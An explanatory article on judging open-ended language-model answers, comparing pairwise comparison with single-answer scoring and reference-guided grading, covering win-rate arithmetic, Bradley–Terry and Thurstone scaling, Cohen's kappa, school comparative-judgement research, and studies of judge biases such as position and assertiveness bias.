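# Judging open-ended AI answers by pairwise comparison, with and without a reference answer

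## How free-form answers are judged by comparison

In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two written answers to the same prompt and decides whether one is better or they tie. Researchers and companies use this method to evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because many of the requests people make have no single correct answer. A request for advice or a cover letter can have hundreds of good answers with almost no sentences in common. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so many evaluations now use another language model instead. Evaluators use verdicts from many prompts to rank the models that wrote the answers. Single verdicts can also be used on their own, such as for labeling training data.

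Many of these evaluations use a reference answer, which a person or a model prepares in advance. It may be one of the two answers being compared, or the judge may see it alongside them.

### Why matching against a fixed text fails

A simple program can mark answers to questions that have one right answer. Exact matching gives a point only if the answer is the same string as the reference answer. Word-overlap measures are more lenient. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of an answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from work on automatic summaries, also counts overlap but gives more weight to how much of the reference the answer covers. F1, a simpler measure, is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts.

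Suppose someone asks, "The soil in my pothos pot is always wet and the leaves are turning yellow. What should I do?" A gardener's reference answer is "Water it less often and let the soil dry out between waterings." One candidate answer is "Hold off until the top of the pot feels dry; roots rot when they sit in wet compost." Another is "Water it more often and never let the soil dry out between waterings." Exact matching gives both zero. Word-overlap F1 gives the first answer only 0.13, although its advice is sound, because it shares just "the" and "dry" with the reference. It gives the second 0.88 because most of the words match, although following that advice would kill the plant.

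Experiments on real conversations support the same conclusion as this contrived example. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared BLEU, ROUGE and several related measures with human judgements of chatbot replies. The word-overlap measures had a small positive correlation with the human judgements on casual Twitter exchanges and none on technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) offers the likely explanation that a remark in conversation has many valid replies, some of which share no words with the one in the dataset. Overlap is a poor measure even for questions with short answers that a reader can copy from a passage. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), F1 reached a correlation of at most 0.451 with human judgements of correctness (1 would be perfect), while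 the weakest of three language models acting as judge reached 0.653.

One exception is *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, which found a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and the grades that human reviewers gave 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Legal solutions presumably cite the same provisions and follow the same steps, so a good one has to look somewhat like the reference solution. The reviewers also graded with a rubric based on that solution, which would produce some correlation under any sensible measure. Overlap can therefore work where good answers resemble each other, but free-form answers mostly don't.

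### One comparison from start to finish

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. Their division of judging formats into pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and reference-guided grading is the usual one. In single-answer grading, or pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it, in their case from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading is better understood as an addition to either of the other formats. Zheng and colleagues published instructions for judging two candidate answers with a reference answer, and for judging one.

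Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, shows how people run pairwise comparison today. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reprints the benchmark's instructions to the judge and gives one way to calculate the results. Suppose the model under evaluation wrote the answer that advised holding off on watering the pothos, and an opposing model wrote the answer that advised watering it more.

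The judge, a language model, receives the prompt and both answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the two answers with its own and corrects any mistakes it finds. At this step it should catch the advice to keep wet soil wet. Next it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where the prompt calls for that. It also looks for missing information, and might note that neither answer mentions drainage holes. After explaining its assessment, it must choose one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

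The judge then compares the same answers in the opposite order because of position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two lists of advice on business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the list shown first for being more detailed, and after the swap it preferred the other list for the same reason.

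Yorke converts the labels into numbers from −2 to +2, so that a positive number always means the judge preferred the candidate, whether it appears first or second. The score for a prompt is the average of the numbers from the two orders. If the judge finds the hold-off answer slightly better when it comes first (+1) and significantly better when it comes second (+2), the score is +1.5. The table adds three invented prompts.

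| Prompt | Candidate in first place | Candidate in second place | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow leaves | +1 | +2 | +1.5 | win |
| Second prompt | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | win |
| Third prompt | +1 | −1 | 0 | tie |
| Fourth prompt | −2 | −2 | −2 | loss |

On the third prompt, the judge chose whichever answer came first, so averaging the results from both orders gives a tie. Swapping the order prevents position bias from producing a win for either side there, but it does not show what verdict an unbiased judge would have given.

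The win rate is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, with a tie counted as half. Two wins, a tie and a loss make 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Other rules score the same eight labels differently. Yorke also computes a graded score, 50 + 25 × (mean score), which runs from 0 to 100. The heavy defeat on the fourth prompt cancels the narrower wins, so the four averages sum to zero, the graded score is 50 and the two models are level. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose hypotheses, expresses the same scale as win shares of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the five labels. Arena-Hard's own rule counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half. Applied to each label in the table, that gives 6.5 wins out of 14, or 46%.

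Zheng and colleagues used a more cautious rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any inconsistency counts as a tie. The second prompt then becomes a tie, and the win rate falls to 50%. They also mention judging each pair only once, in a random order, which takes half as many judgments and lets the bias cancel over many prompts. That may be good enough for an average, but individual verdicts can still be biased.

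None of these rules is wrong. The graded score treats the step from "tie" to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "slightly" to "significantly better", and Yorke says this spacing is a choice. Percentages from different evaluations can't be compared until one knows how each evaluation counted ties and strong preferences.

A model's win rate also depends on its opponent. A win rate of 60% against a weak opponent may be a worse result than 40% against a strong one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines the win rate against a baseline as the average expected verdict over all prompts, with the baseline model held constant. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, compare every candidate with the same opponent for this reason. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the original version of Arena-Hard, which had 500 prompts,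 each judged with the answers in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model.

### Opponent, guide and key

Judging "with a reference" can mean at least three different procedures, and the same sentence about the pothos can serve as the reference answer in all of them.

When the reference answer is the opponent, the judge compares it with the candidate's reply and says which is better, usually without knowing which is the reference. For example, the reference might be "Water it less often and let the soil dry out between waterings." The reference serves as a baseline, and the candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its reply.

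A judge can use a reference answer as a guide, comparing each of the two candidates with it and noting any errors this reveals before choosing between them. The reference itself is not one of the answers being judged. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding one answer from Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 model to the instructions of much smaller judges, which judged every pair in both orders.

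When the reference answer is used as a key, the judge marks a single candidate against it, much as a teacher marks an exam using a model solution. The result is a mark, or just "correct" or "incorrect". There is no win rate because the candidate isn't compared with another candidate.

Zheng and colleagues give an arithmetic example of why a judge might need a reference answer. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as judge, worked through the sum, arrived at $295 and declared that answer correct. It got the total right when the researchers gave it the problem without the candidates' answers, so they concluded that those answers had misled it. Their remedy was to have the judge model solve the problem separately first, then show it its own solution as the reference. Arena-Hard's instruction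 to write an answer first is a weaker form of this remedy, because the judge can already see both candidates' answers when it writes its own.

The three jobs also differ in what happens when the reference answer is bad. Suppose the gardener had mistakenly written "Water it more often." If that reference is the opponent, every sensible candidate beats it, so the win rate does little to show which candidate is best. If it is a guide, it may push the judge towards the worse of two candidates. If it is the key, it does the most direct damage, because a judge who follows it will mark correct advice as wrong. A reference that is good but narrow causes a different problem. A judge with a key may take marks off an equally good answer that takes another approach, which is a milder form of the weakness of exact matching. This is less of a problem when the reference is the opponent, since the judge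 only has to decide which answer is better, not whether the two agree.

### From verdicts to strengths

A win rate describes results against particular opponents. To place many answers or models on one scale when not every pair has been compared, one needs an assumption about how differences in quality produce wins and losses. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the observation that someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting several times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He inferred that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he built the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

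In Thurstone's simplest case every specimen fluctuates by the same amount. Let the typical values of two specimens be μ1 and μ2, and let the standard deviation of each be σ. If the fluctuations are independent, the difference between the two perceived values has mean μ1 − μ2 and variance σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The first specimen wins whenever that difference is positive, which happens with probability

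P = Φ((μ1 − μ2)/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Two equal specimens give Φ(0), which is one half. A specimen that wins 75% of the time must be about 0.95σ better, because Φ reaches 0.75 at 0.674 and 0.674 × √2 is 0.95.

Most current work on language models uses a close relative, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a strength θi, and the probability that i beats j is

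P = 1/(1 + exp(θj − θi)).

Rearranging this gives the odds of winning, P/(1 − P), as exp(θi − θj). A 75% chance of winning means odds of 3 to 1, so the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, describe the two formulas as members of one family, which differ in whether the curve linking a gap to a probability is logistic or normal. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows that replacing the normal distribution in Thurstone's model of noisy strengths with an exponential distribution gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

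The assumption that gaps between items add up matters when two items have not been compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gaps add up to 2 ln 3, and A should beat C 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula gives 91%. The results are so close that the choice between the two models rarely matters in practice. Whether real judges' verdicts add up this way has to be tested with data.

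Public rankings usually stretch the Bradley–Terry scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 1,795,852 human comparisons of chatbots and reported strengths in the units of chess's Elo system, where a lead of Δ points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 191 points. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, and the zero point has to be chosen. The paper fixed it by setting one version of GPT-4 to 1000.

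These formulas do not account for ties. Thurstone did not allow "equal" as a judgement, and the chatbot analysis counted each tie as half a win for each side. It treated votes that both answers were bad in the same way, so two equally excellent answers affected the results just as two useless ones did. *Before the Action* uses an extension of the model with a separate parameter for ties.

The formulas also require proportions from repeated comparisons. If a judge compares a pair once and prefers the first answer, the observed proportion is 100%, and the best-fitting gap in strength is infinite. Thurstone assumed that one observer would compare each pair many times. Evaluators of language models mostly pool comparisons across different prompts instead. The "fluctuation" in their data therefore comes both from judges' inconsistency and from models doing better on some prompts than on others,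 and the estimated strength describes the model rather than any one answer.

A proportion of 75% can arise in different ways. Every judge may choose the first answer three times in four, or three quarters of judges may always choose it and the rest never. The formula gives a gap of 1.10 in both cases. Thurstone saw this difficulty and thought it safe to extend the method from one observer to a group as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen. Such splits may be a small worry with handwriting, but one would expect them with advice, humour or tone.

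### Reliability, validity and kappa

A judge's verdicts can change when nothing else has changed, or they can be consistent but wrong. Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree. The most direct way to check a judge's reliability is to run the same set-up twice on the same answers. The share of verdicts that differ is called the test–retest disagreement. Validity is how well the verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. Depending on the purpose, that may be factual correctness, the preferences of people in general, or the preference of one particular person.

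Researchers often check validity by asking how frequently a judge agrees with human raters. Raw agreement flatters, because two judges who knew nothing would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe).

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

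A judge who always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but worthless. If the judge sees the same 100 pairs twice, the verdicts are identical and the test–retest disagreement is zero. If the better answer stands first in 50 of the pairs, the judge is right 50 times, chance agreement is also 50%, and kappa is (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. If the better answer stands first in 80 of the pairs, agreement rises to 80%, but so does chance agreement, and kappa is still zero. Order swapping exposes the fault, because every pair comes out as a tie and every candidate gets a win rate of exactly 50%.

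*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses the same imaginary judge to explain how two of the language models it tested could combine very high repeatability with a marked position bias. It also reports that a judge with 85% raw agreement with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from Zheng and colleagues, has a kappa of only about 0.48. That drop seems too large to come from the correction for chance alone, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes pairs that the human raters called ties. If the kappa includes them, disagreement over what counts as a tie would explain part of the gap. The advice to report kappa still seems sound, provided that both figures cover the same pairs.

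Pointwise scoring can go wrong in the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, marked 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same mark all three times, but its marks had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average marks of nine human raters. The human raters agreed almost perfectly, so noise in their marks cannot explain the gap. The case shows that repeated marking cannot reveal an error the judge makes every time. Both judges are weak by late-2026 standards, and the answers came from a very small model, so the size of the gap may be different for better judges.

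A judge whose individual verdicts are inconsistent can still give a reliable average over hundreds of prompts, as long as the inconsistency does not favor one side.

### The views in dispute

Researchers broadly share this machinery and disagree about which format to trust.

Some researchers argue that judges should compare answers instead of scoring each one. People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a score, and two raters may mean different things by "7 out of 10". Webb and Picinali make this argument about listening tests, where people rate the quality of processed sound, but it also applies to text.

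Some prefer to score each answer separately because pairwise comparison requires many more judgments. Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 models need 190 comparisons per prompt but only 20 scores. A score also describes an answer on its own, whereas the better of two answers may still be bad. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparison scales poorly, but warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift more when the judge model changes.

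A third position is that the choice between comparing and scoring matters less than whether the judge knows what a good answer looks like. If a judge can't work out the price of ten books, a better format won't help, but a reference answer will. Jayarao and colleagues note that how much a reference helps depends on its quality, and that it helps less reliably on open-ended prompts, which are the ones people began using comparison to judge.

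The last view holds that the right verdict depends on who asked the question. On Chatbot Arena, a public site which Zheng and colleagues set up, users ask two anonymous models their own questions and vote for the reply they prefer. Someone with a dying pothos may want one line of instruction, while a keen gardener may want to hear about root rot, and each is right about their own case. Pooling such votes gives each model a single strength score, which doesn't capture what either user wants. On this view, the person who asked should be the judge, and anyone who judges in their place needs to know something about them.

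## Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

Schools had to choose between scoring and comparing before AI developers did. An examiner can give each essay a mark, or can read two essays and say which is better. Researchers in Britain tested the comparative method on pupils' work in the 2000s, and their main argument for it applies almost unchanged to AI answers. The statistical error that made some of their scales look more reliable than they were can also affect comparisons of AI answers.

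### Why examiners turned to comparison

The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt set out the central argument in 2004. A strict examiner and a lenient one will give the same essay different marks. If both have to say which of two essays is more thorough, they can still agree, even if the lenient one thinks both are thorough and the strict one thinks neither is. Suppose examiner j perceives essay i as having quality qi + sj, where sj is the examiner's leniency. A mark reports that sum, so it mixes up the essay with the examiner. A comparison depends only on the difference,

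(q1 + sj) − (q2 + sj) = q1 − q2,

and the leniency drops out.

This works only if the examiner is equally lenient towards both essays. If one examiner cares most about spelling and another about ideas, s depends on the essay as well as the examiner, and it no longer cancels. Comparison therefore removes differences in how lenient examiners are overall, but not disagreement about what makes an essay good. Similarly, comparison can help if a language model judge gives almost everything 8 out of 10, but not if it overrates confident prose.

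A second argument is that a list of criteria leaves out part of what an experienced teacher knows. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that skilled people recognise quality they cannot put into rules. One teacher complained that exam boards' criteria sometimes didn't fit an excellent piece of design work.

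Kimbell took part in the project at Goldsmiths in London that turned Pollitt's idea into a working system. In a small trial, six judges each made 40 comparisons among 20 portfolios of design work whose rank order the team already knew. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.89. In the full trial, 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared portfolios from 357 pupils. They made 3,416 comparisons, about 19 per portfolio and less than 6% of all possible pairs.

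The system could work with so few because it chose the pairs as it went along, which is why the method is called adaptive comparative judgement. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three paired portfolios that had the same number of wins, as a Swiss chess tournament does. From then on, the software re-estimated every portfolio's strength after each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, which gives the stronger portfolio odds of about 2 to 1.

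The designers chose close pairs because a comparison with a predictable winner provides little information. If the stronger portfolio wins with probability p, the statistical information in one comparison is p(1 − p). This is highest for an even match, at 0.25. At the chosen odds of 2 to 1 it is 0.22, about 90% of the maximum, but it falls to 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. The designers avoided exactly even matches because judges find them hard to decide.

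### How many comparisons a reliable scale needs

Comparative studies usually report a figure called scale separation reliability. Let V be the variance of the estimated strengths and E the average of their squared standard errors. Then

reliability = (V − E)/V.

The estimates vary partly because the scripts differ in quality and partly because of error. The formula gives the share of the variation that is not due to error. In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation of the strengths was 4.45 times the typical error, so the reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95, which is very high for school assessment.

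Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, pooled 49 assessments to see how many comparisons a given reliability requires. A reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, later reanalysed 101 datasets and concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

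Comparing every pair among 100 essays takes 4,950 comparisons, but giving each essay 12 comparisons takes only 600, because each comparison counts towards two essays. This weakens the usual complaint that pairwise comparison takes too much work. With a fixed number of comparisons per item, the total grows in proportion to the number of items, as it does with marking. Comparison still takes much more reading, because judges read each essay 12 times and a marker reads it once.

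One Cambridge study is titled *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* If 12 people see each essay, their combined opinion should be more reliable than one person's mark, whether they compare essays or score them. A fair test would set comparison against the average of several marks, but school researchers often set it against a single mark.

### The dispute over adaptive pairing

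*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that choosing close pairs can inflate the reliability figure, giving values above 0.8 for random data, where the true reliability is zero.

Judges who pick winners by flipping coins illustrate the likely mechanism. After three rounds, some scripts have three wins through luck alone. Adaptive pairing then matches these scripts with each other, and the model estimates each winner as stronger for beating an apparently strong opponent. Few comparisons link the lucky scripts to the unlucky ones, so there is little evidence to correct the gap between their estimates. The estimated strengths spread out, V grows faster than E, and the formula counts the spread as real differences in quality.

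The problem also appeared with real judges. Digital Assess, the company that ran the software, had two separate teams rank the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability figure was 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The figures had been much closer in two studies of mathematics work, where reliability was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

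Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then compared adaptive and random pairing on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. The adaptive scale had a reported reliability of 0.97. To estimate how far the scale had stretched, they had judges compare every pair in a subset of the essays. The corrected reliability was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. The adaptive scale was therefore probably still more precise, but the random scale agreed slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' ability. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) adds that the penalties some platforms build into their estimates do not remove the bias.

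Pollitt replied with his own simulations, in which he assumed that scripts differ in quality as widely as earlier adaptive studies had found. This reasoning is circular, because Bramley had argued that adaptive studies exaggerate the spread.

The software developers' reply was more useful. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, whose work Kimbell describes, simulated judging sessions with 100 items and accepted that the inflation was real. It was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges could not discriminate well. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 apart on the strength scale and ignoring the reliability figure until round 15. At a gap of 1.5, the stronger item wins 82% of the time and a comparison provides about 60% of the maximum information, so much of the efficiency that adaptivity was meant to provide is lost. Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that the new settings seemed sensible, but still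 asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble.

For language-model judges it often won't be, because extra verdicts are inexpensive and random pairing avoids most of the distortion. Any ranking of AI models that picks the next pair from the current standings runs the risk Bramley identified. A simple safeguard is to divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's verdicts and see how well the two scales agree. Kinnear and colleagues examine this check, called split-halves reliability, alongside the formula.

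### What model judges gain from seeing two answers

Some of the examiners' argument also applies to language models. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, had models grade answers on a detailed five-point scale. The judges did better when they saw both answers to a prompt instead of one at a time, and their accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose by up to 18 percentage points. Even with three graded examples in their instructions, judges that saw one answer at a time were still about 15 points less accurate on preferences, on average.

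The judges in *MENLO* gave each answer its own grade even when they saw two. This experiment supports showing a judge a second answer for context without requiring it to report only which one is better.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested both methods on predicting how hard exam questions are, where the true difficulty was known from real candidates. Six open models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 and also judged which of two questions was harder, with each question compared to about 40 others. Scores derived from the comparisons tracked true difficulty better than the ratings did in 11 of 12 cases. The best judge's correlation with true difficulty rose from 0.349 with ratings to 0.424 with comparisons on one medical exam, and from 0.411 to 0.439 on another.

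Comparison used far more judgments than scoring, however. For the first exam's 667 questions, each judge gave 667 ratings but 27,040 verdicts, because it saw every pair in both orders. With only five comparisons per question, the best judge's advantage halved on the first exam and disappeared on the second. Most judges reached about 95% of their full performance with 10 to 15 comparisons, close to the numbers from school assessment.

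More comparisons barely helped the weakest model, whose correlation on the first exam rose from 0.158 with five comparisons per question to 0.174 with 40. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rated each test question once and reached correlations of 0.443 and 0.488, about the same as the best combinations of signals from the open models. The models were judging exam questions, not free-form answers, but the result suggests that switching to a better judge can help as much as switching to comparison.

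### How a comparison can magnify the wrong difference

People who prefer scoring answers one at a time object mainly that a side-by-side view draws attention to whatever differs most visibly. If two answers give the same advice about a pothos but one sounds more confident, the judge can only compare how confident they sound. A judge who reads them separately may give both a 6.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges, both comparing answers and scoring them separately. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The judges' preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when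 they compared the two directly, and in about 9% when the preference was implied by separate scores from 1 to 7. These rates were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for small and large judges.

A low switching rate can be a sign of insensitivity as well as fairness, since a judge who gave every answer a 5 would never switch. On MT-Bench, where the question is which answer is better overall, a change of tone might make an answer better, so a switch could be justified. Tripathi and colleagues say that the test measures how far judges move from their first preference, not how accurate they are.

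Their other experiment deals with both problems. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider nothing else. When both answers obeyed every rule and differed only in style, judges scoring them separately gave equal marks to 85% to 93% of pairs. Judges comparing them directly declared a tie for only 2% to 7%, though they were allowed to. The researchers then broke one, two or all three rules in one answer, and both methods usually identified the better one. When they also made the faulty answer sound assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scoring stayed steady. This suggests that the equal marks were not just a failure to notice differences in quality, at least for faults as definite as these.

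The same weakness can distort a ranking. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose well up a ranking based on pairwise comparisons but moved less in one based on individual scores. A developer could use this to raise a model's rank without improving the model.

Comparisons can also contradict each other in a way that individual scores cannot. In another test, Llama 3 judges preferred answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in about 8% to 11% of cases.

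All of the judges in these experiments are weak by late-2026 standards, and the researchers read the verdicts from the probabilities of the answer labels, without letting the judges reason first. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning first would fix the problem.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, asked judges to explain their reasoning, then reviewed 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the worse answer but chose that answer anyway. One prompt asked for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other listed nine uses of AI. The judge picked the list for its breadth.

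In PrePair, a proposed remedy, the judge first analyses each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers with both analyses and chooses between them. This takes one extra call per answer, but an evaluator can reuse each analysis whenever the same answer appears in another pair.

Jeong and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of answer pairs with human labels. The first, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. The second has 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

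| Judge | Adversarial pairs: scored separately | Compared | PrePair | Ordinary pairs: scored separately | Compared | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Every judge did better on adversarial pairs when it scored the answers separately and better on ordinary pairs when it compared them, so the table supports both sides of the argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared adversarial pairs, which means the decoys misled it. But the disadvantage of comparing these pairs fell from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. If that trend has continued, the choice of format matters much less on such pairs for current judges.

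The large gap on ordinary pairs is probably partly due to coarse scoring. The MT-Bench judges gave whole-number scores, and two answers with the same score counted as a tie. Jeong and colleagues used a finer score on a separate set of 358 pairs without ties, and the gap was small. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.2% with separate scoring and 93.9% with comparison. The two sets differ in other ways, so the finer score may not be the only reason the gap was smaller.

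PrePair recovered most or all of the accuracy that the weaker judges had lost on adversarial pairs, but lowered accuracy by up to 3 points on ordinary ones. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the same kind of analysis with both answers in view raised its accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.6%, and asking it just to explain itself before choosing lowered its accuracy to 31.7%. The improvement came from hiding the other answer during the analysis, though GPT-4o did equally well with both answers in view.

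### Reviewing papers at the same base rate

The better of two answers may still be bad, so rejecting bad answers requires a threshold, which a score out of ten seems to provide.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that individual scores can be worse than comparisons on this point, and identified the cause. They gave GPT-4o mini the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10. It also chose the better paper in 1,160 pairs, an average of ten comparisons per paper, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings rescaled to the same range. A score of 6 or more counted as acceptance.

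Both methods ordered the papers about equally well. The correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for direct rating and 0.410 for comparison, a difference well within sampling error. But the two methods made very different decisions. Direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. Comparison also agreed more closely with the reviewers' decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.267 against 0.034 for direct rating, so it looks much better on this evidence.

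This happened because the model had given 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8. It had scored better papers higher within that range, but almost no papers fell below the threshold. The comparative scale could not bunch up this way, because the researchers had fixed its lowest value at 1 and its highest at 10.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's threshold to reject 59.5% of papers, the share that human reviewers had scored below 6. Kappa for direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of 0.079 for comparison. Comparison's earlier advantage had come from where its scores fell relative to the threshold, not from better judgement. Direct rating also used about a quarter as many model calls.

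They also tested multiple marking on the 232 papers by giving direct rating as many calls as comparison, five per paper, and averaging the five scores. The averaged scores had a correlation of 0.482 with reviewers, compared with 0.396 for a single run of direct rating and 0.410 for comparison. Direct rating also kept its lead in kappa at matched rejection rates. At least for this judge, repeated marking was a better use of the calls than comparing.

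The study has limits that could have hurt comparison's results. Elo ratings depend on the order in which verdicts arrive, and Huang and Zhou say that fitting a Bradley–Terry model would have been stronger. The judge was an old model and saw only abstracts. On 126 papers with citation data, comparison tracked both reviewers' scores and citations better than rating did, so neither method is consistently better. Neither judged papers well, and on the full set, rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than any method Huang and Zhou tried. Setting the threshold also requires knowing roughly what share of the work is bad, which an evaluator may have to estimate from a human-graded sample.

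Many studies apply one fixed threshold to both comparison and scoring, or let coarse scores produce ties, and then attribute the difference in results to comparison itself. This is a serious problem for the claim that comparison gives better judgements of quality. A study needs to match thresholds and budgets before it can show which format helps the judge detect more differences in quality.

### Criteria and finer scores

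People who prefer scoring can improve on a vague "7 out of 10" by telling the judge what earns each mark, or by getting more from the judge than a single whole number.

Marking criteria work well when experts know what a good answer must contain. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' mathematics exam answers, with a step-by-step marking scheme and a reference solution for each problem. When a second person marked 50 of the answers with the same scheme, the two marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. People can evidently share a scale if the scheme is specific enough, which removes much of Pollitt's reason for comparing answers.

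Model judges used the same schemes far less well. The best of four, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark on 38% of students' answers and was off by at least two points on 26%. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 41%. Mao and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Pro's large errors and found that the most common was giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. The same model matched the experts on 68% of solutions written by AI, so the students' less predictable mistakes seem to have been part of the difficulty. Newer judges may do better, but in this study a good marking scheme wasn't enough to make the models mark accurately.

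Judges can also use criteria in pairwise comparison. In one of Jeong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own criteria for the prompt and then compared the two answers. Its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 36% to 54%, a gain similar to PrePair's, and using both methods together gave 58%. Much of the benefit attributed to scoring may come from making the judge set criteria before it compares the answers.

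Criteria are harder to write for cover letters or advice, which can be good in different ways. Long lists also bring back the problem the teachers complained about, that an answer can satisfy every item and still be poor, or be excellent for a reason that isn't on the list.

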